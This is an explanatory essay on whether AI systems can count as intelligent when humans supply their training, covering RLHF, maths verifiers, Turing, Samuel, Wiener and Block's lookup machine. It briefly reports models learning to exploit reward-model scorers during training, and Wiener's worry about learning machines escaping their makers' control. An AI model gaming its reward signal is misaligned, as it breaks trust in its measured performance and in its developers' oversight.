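# Can an AI system be intelligent if humans do the work of improving it?

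## What humans contribute to an AI system, and what is in dispute

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It gets its abilities from training rather than line-by-line programming. Training automatically adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. People still do a great deal of work to make training succeed. They write examples, grade answers, set exercises and decide what the model should become good at. Some critics conclude that the intelligence belongs to those people and that the model is a tool that carries it. Others reply that where an ability came from does not settle whose it is. The dispute is partly philosophical, but it also depends on who does what when a model improves.

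### How developers make a language model

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns from large collections of human text to predict which words are likely to follow a passage (*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026). The training algorithm compares each prediction with the word the human author wrote and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable next time. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give an unusually full account of the process in *Olmo 3*, because their employer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data and code for every stage. Their models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from crawled sources, including academic papers, and then on another 100 billion that the team selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. For the larger model, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of the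 56 days of training.

A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions, so developers train it further on human demonstrations and preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained the model to imitate those answers, using a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked alternative answers from the model, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the researchers trained the language model on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model in place of the contractors to score its answers. The contractors preferred the retrained model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, even when the retrained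 model was more than a hundred times smaller. Both had the same architecture, so the difference came from the human data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

Developers rarely do reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) just once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a continuing process in which they revise the preference data and the reward models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that paid workers still choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the model to find its weaknesses. It also reports that other models generated part of the training data, so a new model no longer learns only from human text.

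The remaining stage is trial and error. Developers need skill to build training environments, which are sets of tasks that can be scored automatically. The model attempts the tasks many times, a program scores the attempts without anyone reading them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The human part of all this is improvement work, meaning everything that makes a system more able, and it comes in four kinds:

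- supplying examples for the model to imitate;
- judging its outputs;
- designing the tasks it practises on and the tests that score it;
- direction-setting, which means choosing which problems are worth working on and which results to trust.

### How a model learns school mathematics

Humans first set the direction of research by choosing which problems to work on. In 2021, even the largest language models struggled with word problems that a bright middle-school pupil can solve. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) chose such problems without any input from an algorithm. They wanted problems that were hard enough for the models to fail at and simple enough for progress to be likely.

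Contractors then wrote 8,500 example problems with worked solutions in ordinary language, sometimes starting from questions that GPT-3 had generated. Other contractors solved every problem again, and the researchers fixed or discarded any whose answers didn't match. They set aside about 1,000 problems for testing and trained GPT-3 models to imitate the solutions to the rest. People decided which problems to include, what counted as a solution and how much of the working to show. When the researchers trained a model with 6 billion weights to give only the final answer, without the working, its success rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The training algorithm determined how each weight changed, and therefore how the model would respond to problems that no contractor had written.

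Human decisions shape an AI system even when they are mistaken. In a sample problem from Cobbe and colleagues, Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six. Three people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five, which leaves 14. The printed solution mistakenly adds an extra 3 to the number of sodas drunk and gets 11. An algorithm that trains on this solution has no other standard of correctness, so it will push the model towards 11.

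Judgements of outputs can be coarse or fine. Cobbe and colleagues used coarse ones. They had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution by whether its final answer matched the contractors' answer, and trained a "verifier" to predict the mark. With a verifier to pick the best of 100 attempts, a model with 6 billion weights slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that had only imitated the examples. But this marking does not catch solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected finer judgements by having people label 800,000 separate steps in 75,000 machine-written solutions to 12,000 harder problems. The labellers decided whether each step was correct and reasonable, and the algorithm used their labels to derive a way of scoring steps that nobody had read.

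Much of that labour can now be avoided. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a later method, Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue from a step several times and estimates the step's quality from whether those continuations reach the correct answer. Humans no longer need to label the steps, but the method still requires a known correct answer.

The same sort of problem then serves as an exercise. In the last training stages of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, a model practises on problems from Cobbe's collection and from a harder one called MATH, and a program scores the answers; *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) sets out the recipe. The arithmetic of such practice is simple. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek used, which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explains, the model writes 16 answers to a question, each answer *i* receives a reward $r_i$, and the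 algorithm computes how far that answer stands above or below its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and four of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the words of the correct answers more probable and the words of the wrong answers less probable. If all 16 are correct, no answer scores above the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. For this reason, the Olmo 3 team discarded tasks that the model already solved too often, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026).

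At this stage people choose the questions, supply the correct answers and write the scoring rule. DeepSeek's researchers also required the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, but left the form of that reasoning to the training algorithm. During training, the answers grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches. Its score on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody had written demonstrations for this stage, but the model had already been pretrained, so it is unclear how much of the new behaviour came from human reasoning in the pretraining data.

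People also set the direction throughout. DeepSeek-AI left out the demonstrations because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might hold the model back. They chose not to use a reward model to score the mathematics because they had seen models learn to exploit such scorers during training. When the finished model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, they built a successor with an extra reward for keeping to one language, and accepted slightly worse performance to make the text readable.

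### Whose loop?

In human-in-the-loop training, human judgement supplies or approves the signal that changes the system. The contractors' rankings at OpenAI are a clear example. Practice against an answer key is closer to borderline, because people wrote the key but nobody judges the 16 answers. Developers can also withdraw human review from the process gradually.

The term "human-in-the-loop" is commonly used for both oversight and training. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) defines it as a set of oversight mechanisms for systems that run AI models, at any stage from data collection to everyday operation. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) notes that the term is broad but often means training in which human input improves the system. Only the training sense bears on where a system's abilities come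 from, because people can supervise a system without improving it. For example, a bank employee who confirms or rejects a program's fraud warnings doesn't improve the program unless someone uses those decisions to train it.

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, distinguish AI systems by who makes the decisions. In a human-in-the-loop system, as they use the term, the machine decides and people guide it with labels, corrections or advice. Their example is a program that recommends videos. Users can correct it, but the program chooses what to show. In an AI-in-the-loop system, a person decides and the machine assists. For example, a doctor prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury, and a program suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The doctor may keep the prescription because the pain is acute, or may change it, and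 could still treat patients without the program.

Natarajan and colleagues argue that many systems called "human-in-the-loop", where the machine is the main actor, are really "AI-in-the-loop", where a person decides with the machine's help. They say this mistake leads people to test the wrong thing. Accuracy is a fair measure of a machine that decides by itself, but for one that assists a doctor, it matters more whether patients do better. One arrangement can also contain the other, as when a program identifies drug interactions as part of a diagnosis that a doctor makes. Natarajan and colleagues consider current general-purpose models better suited to the human-in-the-loop arrangement, with people monitoring the model or giving its text a thumbs up or down. So a machine can make the decisions once it is in use, even if humans were heavily involved in training it.

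### The argument

People who discuss what humans contribute to AI often treat three claims as one: that present systems are not intelligent, that they do not improve themselves, and that they are tools. Each can be true without the others. A thermostat that adjusts its own timing after every heating cycle improves itself in a small way, but it is still an unintelligent tool. Someone who measures intelligence by what a system can do may call a system intelligent even if people did all the work of improving it.

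The claim that AI is a tool need not depend on the human work that goes into training it, such as labelling data. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues that AI is a tool because agents act with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on themselves, and machines currently cannot do these things.

The argument at issue links all three claims:

P1. A system is intelligent only if its gains in ability come from itself.

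P2. The gains of present AI systems come from human judgement.

C1. So present AI systems are not intelligent.

C2. So they are tools.

C1 follows from the premises if "come from" means the same thing in both and a gain that comes from human judgement cannot also come from the system. These conditions need checking in the mathematics case, because people wrote the questions and the scoring rule while the algorithm found the reasoning that scored well. C2 also needs the premise that an artefact without intelligence of its own is a tool.

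The argument attracts people for different reasons, and they seldom state all of it. Sarkar's reason, in *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”* (2023), is fairness. Sarkar writes that with ordinary software, credit goes to the toolmaker and the tool user. In Sarkar's account, AI also depends on data labellers, often poorly paid workers in poor countries, and talk of "collaborating" with a machine gives their credit to the machine. Sarkar cites Kenyan workers who earned less than two dollars an hour labelling toxic text for ChatGPT's filters, and considers it both more accurate and fairer to call AI a tool. The scholar Kate Crawford likewise called AI "neither artificial nor intelligent" in an interview in MIT Technology Review, *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power* (2021). Crawford pointed to the minerals and human labour that go into AI, and rejected the idea that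 computers grow up if people train them like children.

Others defend a richer idea of human intelligence. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, says AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks "but not the ability to think". It contrasts machine training with how a person's intelligence grows through bodily experience, emotion and relationships. It also treats AI as a product of human intelligence.

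The history of automation also makes the argument somewhat more intuitive. Grace (2020), in *Automated intelligence is not AI*, points out that toasting bread once took a person who watched it and adjusted its distance from the fire, whereas a toaster needs only the right distance and time. Making the toaster took intelligence, but nobody thinks the toaster is intelligent. A chocolate mould likewise captures its maker's knowledge of a rabbit's shape without being intelligent.

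Sarkar suggests that technology firms hide the labelling work partly to preserve an air of magic for customers, and partly to let investors believe that the business can grow without ever more human labour. Anyone who doubts that it can has a reason to find P2 appealing, whatever they think about intelligence.

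## Teacher and pupil: who gets the credit for what a machine does

The view that a machine's achievements belong to its makers is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. The last note contains a table of instructions for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many parts of mathematics. Babbage provided the formulas and Lovelace worked out the steps. In the same note she warned readers not to exaggerate the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow an analysis, but it had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

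This is a fair description of the Bernoulli program. Babbage and Lovelace had decided every step, so they would have deserved the credit for a correct answer. It is less clear who deserves the credit for the answers of a machine that people train.

### Turing's teacher

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing first answered the objection that a machine's intelligence is "nothing but a reflection of the intelligence of its creator". He set out to investigate "whether it is possible for machinery to show intelligent behaviour" (quoted in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, 2026), and this was the last of five objections he listed.

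Turing replied that this is like giving a teacher the credit for a pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that the teaching had worked, but would not claim the discoveries without having told the pupil what they were. The teacher might have foreseen roughly what the pupil would do, but not the details.

In Turing's comparison, "credit" is about whose abilities explain a good result, rather than the pay and recognition at issue in Sarkar's complaint about data labellers. That is why the comparison bears on intelligence. If a pupil recites a proof that a teacher dictated, the proof is evidence of the teacher's ability, but only of a good memory in the pupil.

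Under this rule, if a model answers 11 to the soda problem in Cobbe's collection because it has memorised the printed solution, the contractor who made the mistake deserves the blame. When the same model solves a problem that no contractor wrote, the contractors have helped to teach it a method but have not given it the answer.

According to P1, a system is intelligent only if its gains in ability come from itself. If Turing is right, there is reason to doubt this. A good pupil's gains come largely from teachers, but under Turing's rule the pupil still gets credit for what the pupil goes on to do.

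### Education and interference

The second half of Turing's report is about how to educate a machine. He called any outside change to how a machine works "interference". Replacing its parts was "screwdriver interference", and giving it information that alters its later behaviour was "paper interference". People undergo interference almost constantly, he wrote, because they talk to each other and take in sights and sounds. A person who is concentrating comes close to a machine running undisturbed, but earlier interference has largely determined what the person does in that state. Turing thought it unfair to compare a machine straight from the factory with a university graduate, who has had twenty years or more of contact with other people.

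Turing wrote that "the isolated man does not develop any intellectual power". In his account, people spend their first twenty years or so absorbing other people's techniques, and may then make a few discoveries and pass them on. He concluded that the human community as a whole carries out the search for new techniques. Anyone who accepts this can't require an intelligent being's abilities to come from itself alone, because no human would qualify.

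Turing also worked out, on paper, how to train a machine by reward and punishment. The machine starts with most of its rules blank. When no rule covers its situation, it picks an action at random and records it provisionally. A "pleasure" signal from the trainer makes the provisional entries permanent, and a "pain" signal cancels them. Turing managed to turn such a machine into a universal computer, one that can run any program, but he was a little disappointed that the method was not much like teaching a child.

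Another weakness of the result as a model of education is that Turing knew exactly what machine he wanted to produce. *Turing's First Imitation Game* notes that he held that intelligence requires both discipline and initiative. He considered a universal computer the extreme of discipline, and initiative to be whatever else intelligence needs.

In a 1951 talk quoted in *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), Turing said that a trainer could arrange a machine's experiences so that its structure automatically grew "into a previously intended form". He ruled this out as a route to intelligence, calling it "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) concludes from this that a machine qualifies for Turing's test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass.

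So Turing did not think calling something "education" was enough to give the pupil credit. A trainer who fixes the result in advance has communicated it, even if indirectly. The extreme case is the philosopher Ned Block's imagined machine, which looks up every reply in a list people prepared.

### Originality and surprise

Turing answered Lovelace by name in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed that she had no evidence that the Analytical Engine could think for itself. But the engine was designed as a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have run any program, including one that learns. He also pointed out that Lovelace wrote that the engine could do whatever people know how to order it to do, without writing "only", so it might be able to do other things too.

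Another version of the objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who can be certain that their own "original work" did not grow from a seed that a teacher planted, or follow from well-known principles. This is a good reply to anyone who holds machines to a standard that people don't meet, but it doesn't show that any particular machine meets a more reasonable standard.

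Others say that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mainly because he had calculated carelessly. He admitted that a critic could credit such surprises to his own mind, and he didn't pursue the point. His stronger argument was that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume, wrongly, that a mind that learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. If that were true, there would be no merit in working them out. But finding a consequence can take centuries, so a machine that finds one deserves some credit, even if the consequence was implicit in what people gave it.

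Turing proposed programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. He predicted that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". *Formal Raising* (2026) describes this as an early recognition of a central difficulty with modern AI: developers can guide a model's development while understanding only part of what forms inside it.

In the same discussion, Turing gave a way to measure how much a teacher has communicated. If the teacher can only reward and punish, he wrote, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child who had to learn a poem by guessing the words, and was hit for each wrong guess, would be hit many times. So Turing also wanted "unemotional" channels, such as instructions in a language.

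In DeepSeek's practice sessions, the right-or-wrong marks on a model's 16 answers to a question carry at most 16 bits of information, one per answer. A worked solution of several hundred words contains far more, so it cannot have come from the marks. People supplied much more information through the trillions of words of text used in pretraining. Whether a model's answer is its own therefore depends mostly on what it could have copied from that text.

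### Wiener and Samuel

In 1960 two researchers argued over Lovelace's question in the journal *Science*, and this time they had a working example. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play draughts. He explained it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). The program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a sum of this form:

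$$V=w_1f_1+w_2f_2+\dots+w_{16}f_{16}$$

Each $f$ measures a feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each $w$ is the weight the program gives that feature. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. He did not specify how much each one mattered, or even whether it was an advantage or a disadvantage. The program played against another version of itself. It compared its score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. It also replaced features that turned out to be of little use. After eight or ten hours of play, it was better at draughts than Samuel.

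In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used game-playing programs to attack the belief that nothing comes out of a machine unless people put it in. He argued that a learning program changes its own strategy in light of past games, and that its programmer doesn't foresee the resulting tactics or detailed weights. He concluded that these programs show originality and escape their makers' complete control. He conceded that their list of features was rigid, and that they were clumsy at finishing off games they had effectively won because they kept one strategy from start to finish.

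Wiener was mainly worried about control. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine, but they might do so too late. The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output could be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production.

Samuel disagreed, although the program was his own. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in", he wrote, except when a machine malfunctions. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. He argued that a machine has no will and does nothing until someone tells it how to proceed. Any intentions it appears to have are therefore the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who denies this must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and people are as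 mechanical as machines.

The two men agreed about what the program did. Samuel had put in the features and the rule for changing the weights, and the program had arrived at the weights by playing. Samuel counted whatever followed from his instructions as something he had put in. But by that standard, whoever first wrote down the axioms of arithmetic also put in every theorem that follows from them, and later mathematicians discovered nothing by proving them. Turing had described this mistake about consequences ten years earlier.

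Samuel's argument would also leave people without credit for anything, since their abilities follow from genes and experience they did not choose. Samuel avoids this conclusion only by assuming that people have a will that is not mechanical. That may be true, but nothing about learning or draughts supports it. Turing would not have accepted this assumption, since he thought it quite possible that the whole mind is mechanical.

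Samuel is more convincing about responsibility. Commenting on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) still complained of people who blame "the computer for man's failings". He endorsed Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of machines come from human stupidity and not from any independent will. The factory owner is responsible for his bottles even though he didn't foresee them. But being responsible for what a machine does is different from having the ability it displays, since Samuel was responsible for his program and it still beat him at draughts.

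Wiener's argument also has a gap, because unforeseen output is not enough for credit. Turing had written a short program for the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would answer a new number. Its output was unpredictable, as a roll of dice is, but nobody would call the program intelligent. The draughts program impressed people because its unforeseen moves were good ones, game after game.

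A pupil can also earn credit for an answer the teacher foresaw. Examiners know the answers to their own questions, but still give marks to candidates who work them out. They take the marks away if a candidate had seen the answers beforehand. This favours Turing's rule over both Wiener's and Samuel's, because whether the teacher passed on the result matters more than whether the teacher could predict it.

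### How much people owe to teaching

Turing's remark about the isolated man has experimental support. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, gave the same kind of puzzle box to groups of capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and children aged three and four. The box had three stages, each building on the one before, and the rewards were food for the animals and stickers for the children. Sliding a door released a modest reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further to release a better reward, and turning a dial gave access to the best.

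The chimpanzees had 30 hours with the box. One of the 33 reached the third stage, and four more reached the second. The capuchins had 53 hours, and two reached the second stage but none reached the third. The children had only two and a half hours, but in five of the eight groups at least two children reached the third stage. The children told each other what to do, copied each other's actions and shared their stickers, and those who received more of this help tended to get further. The chimpanzees and capuchins did little of this.

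The researchers did not control how much help each child received, so the link between help and success is a correlation. The study also used only one puzzle, which people designed. Still, the result fits what is obvious from schools and libraries, that people learned most of what they can do from others. A strict reading of P1 would count a child's success at the third stage against the child's intelligence whenever a friend had explained the dial.

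The experiment also offers some support for the other side. Chimpanzees usually gained little from watching a successful neighbour. The children could use each other's hints to solve the problem, so they must have brought something to the lesson that the chimpanzees lacked.

### Where a model is unlike a pupil

A human pupil's capacity to learn doesn't come from a teacher. Turing played down this capacity. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that a programmer could easily imitate it. The puzzle box suggests that the mechanism matters a great deal. People designed both a language model's network and the algorithm that trains it, so a critic can credit them even with the model's ability to learn.

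That is true of a model before training, but it is an odd reason to refuse the model credit afterwards. Evolution produced the child's capacity to learn, and children still get credit for what they work out with it. The critic would have to explain why an inherited capacity belongs to the learner but a designed one does not. The critic might answer that engineers have purposes and evolution has none. That difference matters if the engineers wanted to produce a particular answer, as in the training that Turing called cheating. It matters much less if they only wanted a system that was good at mathematics.

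The amount of teaching also differs greatly. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), a child can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times more. At about three-quarters of a word per token, Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens amount to more than 40,000 times 100 million words. Children also see, touch and act, so the word count understates their experience. Some of the gap can be closed. On the language tests in the BabyLM contest, the winning models, which were limited to 100 million words, outperformed models trained on trillions.

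Some researchers define intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. The amount of training data matters for deciding who gets credit, because a model trained on trillions of words is more likely to have been trained on the answer. An examiner would therefore want to set questions that the training data doesn't answer.

The last difference is that a teacher cannot rebuild a pupil. Turing expected the experimenter to try one child machine after another, keep the better ones and redesign them to remove their weaknesses. The experimenter's judgement would replace natural selection. AI developers do much the same. They can discard a model that turns out badly and train another from the start, and the algorithm may adjust every weight in it. According to *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023), Turing imagined that individuals would educate the machines, whose intelligence would grow out of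 their own experiences, and did not imagine that a few companies would have this much power over them.

So the developers deserve more credit for a model's abilities than a teacher does for a pupil's, and probably more than a parent does. But they don't necessarily deserve credit for each thing the model produces. They choose the algorithm and the data and keep the versions that score well, but they don't choose the value of each weight and generally couldn't say what a given weight does. The more narrowly they select for a particular output, the closer they come to supplying it themselves.

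### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics is a hard test for any theory of who deserves credit, because a proof is either valid or not, and if a problem was open until recently, no teacher had an answer to pass on. Two events in late 2026 involved very different amounts of human help.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). The model had received about 4,000 problems, most with a single prompt (Mowshowitz, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). Also on 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can efficiently approximate the best solution to certain problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent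 years on the conjecture, said the proof invents a completely new construction (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) describes how he found it with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

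Samuel's principle gives the builders the credit in both cases, because people built and instructed the systems involved. In the Riemann hypothesis case, this has the strange result that the engineers who trained Claude would get the credit for a proof that, as far as anyone knows, none of them could have written, and Alpöge's guidance would count only as one more instruction. The principle is also impossible to test, since no achievement by a machine could count against it.

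Under Wiener's standard, the machines get credit in both cases, because nobody foresaw the proofs. But nobody foresaw the sign error either. If being unforeseen were enough, the three withdrawn manuscripts would be as original as the ones that held up.

Under Turing's rule, Alpöge deserves credit for the approach communicated to Claude and a share in the proof. Claude deserves credit for the parts that Alpöge had not worked out, which by Alpöge's account included much of the last part of the proof. It is hard to judge how large Claude's contribution was without a detailed record of who suggested what, but mathematicians face the same difficulty when a supervisor and a student publish together. There is less credit to divide for the October manuscripts. Someone who only states an open problem in a prompt gives the model no method for solving it, and has no better claim to the proof than Riemann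 would have to someone else's proof of his hypothesis.

In both cases people chose the problems, which was an important contribution. In a 1947 lecture Turing argued that a machine doing mathematics needs contact with people, so that it can "adapt itself to their standards". *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) takes him to mean that a good machine mathematician is much like a good human one. Human students also learn from others which questions are worth asking. When they answer one, they deserve the credit for the answer, though whoever saw that the question was worth asking deserves some too.

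A defender of P1 can accept all of this and reply that P1 is about gains in ability, not results. The models became good at mathematics because people trained them, whoever deserves credit for the proofs. But then the conclusion from P1 is the same whether Alpöge guided Claude for months or typed one sentence, and it would be the same even if a model with that training proved every open conjecture. Lovelace's own test depended more on the evidence. She said that the engine could not anticipate mathematical truths, which machines did in the autumn of 2026.

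The models may have found their proofs by joining pieces already in their training text. This is probably true to some extent for the October problems, as it is for most human proofs. Turing's rule does not specify how small the pieces must be before joining them counts as the pupil's own work. A model that only has to combine two published lemmas has received most of its answer from others. Moshkovitz judged the construction in the Unique Games proof to be new, which is evidence that nobody had communicated its central idea.

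## Stored answers: when a machine only repeats its makers' intelligence

When a model builds a proof by joining pieces of its training text, it is hard to say how much of the proof is its own. The question is easier when people have written every answer in full and the machine only has to find the right one. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes such a machine. Critics of AI still use this example to argue that a machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers, although Block rejected that as a general rule.

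### A machine that looks everything up

Block argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. This view is a form of the performance criterion, under which only what a system can do matters. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

Block's argument starts from the fact that a person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour. Some of these strings read as conversations in which at least one party always says something sensible. There are an enormous number of them, but a large and clever team with enough time and money could in principle write them all down. Block suggests that the team might imagine a particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha, and decide what she would say.

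The machine stores the whole list on tape. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C. The machine then finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It can continue like this for an hour, whatever the judge types.

This machine is intelligent by the definition Block was attacking. Block himself says it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that "All the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers." If it prints a clever pun, the team can name the colleague who thought of it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

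Block compares the lookup machine to a two-way radio. A radio also gives sensible replies, but only because the person at the other end hears each question and thinks of an answer. The machine's programmers never hear the questions, and they influence the replies only through what they put on the tape. So the machine, unlike the radio, has the capacity to reply sensibly, which is why Block can use it as a counterexample to the definition.

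In another of Block's examples, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's moves into his game with the second, and the second's replies into his game with the first, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. He didn't invent the trick either, but found it in a comic book. His games are no evidence that he is intelligent, because the intelligence behind his moves belongs to others.

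### Human origin is not the fault

The first objection Block answers is that this argument would work against any machine, since people program all of them. He replies that if people ever make an intelligent machine, they will presumably do it by building in mechanisms for learning and solving problems. They will have made the machine intelligent, but "the intelligence it exhibits is its own". He adds that our intelligence would be no less ours even if it were mainly the product of our parents' enormously skilful efforts.

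The lookup machine is different because its makers supplied the replies, while the designers of a learning machine supply only a way of arriving at them. Someone thought of the pun as a response to that exact conversation and recorded both.

In a footnote, Block imagines that the lookup machine arose by cosmic accident, with the same tape but no programmers. He says it would be just as unintelligent, because it would still do only the most elementary processing. The machine is therefore a poor argument for P1, which requires a system's gains to come from itself. Block's account also allows a machine that people designed to be intelligent.

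Block does not say exactly what the lookup machine lacks. He calls it "richness" of processing and suggests it may have something to do with applying abstract principles. He points out that we don't need a full theory of life to refute a definition that counts paper clips as alive. His argument is likewise enough to refute the definition of intelligence, but it leaves open how much more than looking things up a machine must do.

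People who repeat the argument often leave out Block's reply about learning machines. In the comments on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one reader repeated Block's verdict that a large enough lookup table would not be in the least intelligent: "Only the people who programmed it were." Another wrote that language models merely aggregate the products of intelligent people. Block's verdict applies to those models only if aggregating text is like looking it up, which depends on what training produces.

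The first reader also argued, more persuasively, that a thing's origin can be evidence. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree, but they should look more carefully if they know that many people are making imitations. Likewise, it makes sense to check for copied answers in a machine trained on human text, though the check may or may not find any.

### Objections to the lookup machine

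Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner processes. He concludes that Block's example supports a version of behaviourism. But it is hard to find the failing in the behaviour. Block had already argued that the machine could be unable to discuss this morning's news and still be intelligent, since a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years can be. Nor did he think it mattered that the machine stops when its strings run out, since people can't talk forever either.

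Ben-Yami looks for the fault in the machine's answers, and Block in how it produces them. Neither relies on the premise that whatever people have improved is unintelligent, so it makes little difference to P1 which of them is right.

A different objection is that the machine could not exist. Block himself estimated that an hour's conversation would need $10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could manage. He took speech to carry about 5 bits of information per word at 200 words a minute, which gives a rate $\beta$ of about 16.7 bits per second. There are then roughly $2^{\beta t}$ possible conversations lasting $t$ seconds, so a store of $N$ bits can cover at most

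$$t=\frac{\log_2 N}{\beta}$$

Shieber imagined a store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume, a unit vastly smaller than an atom. It would hold $N \approx 5\times10^{183}$ bits, enough for a conversation of $t \approx 37$ seconds. Multiplying the radius by ten would add less than a second. The machine also has to fetch its replies, and because no signal travels faster than light, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a more reasonable storage density, the limit would be under six seconds.

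Block replied in advance that this doesn't matter, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone who suspects a real machine of looking up its replies. A program that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge chooses cannot be using a complete table.

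Block himself suggests that the machine could perhaps use a smaller table and some tricks, since real people misread sentences, get bored and ramble. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) puts the full table at about $10^{17,500}$ entries. He replies that nobody has proposed a way to shrink it significantly without doing serious research on how language and knowledge work. A program built on that research would no longer be trivial.

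Shieber's limit does not apply to a fixed exam, because a phone could store the answers to every school problem in Cobbe's collection. So an hour of open conversation is better evidence against stored answers than a perfect score on questions that have been on the internet for years.

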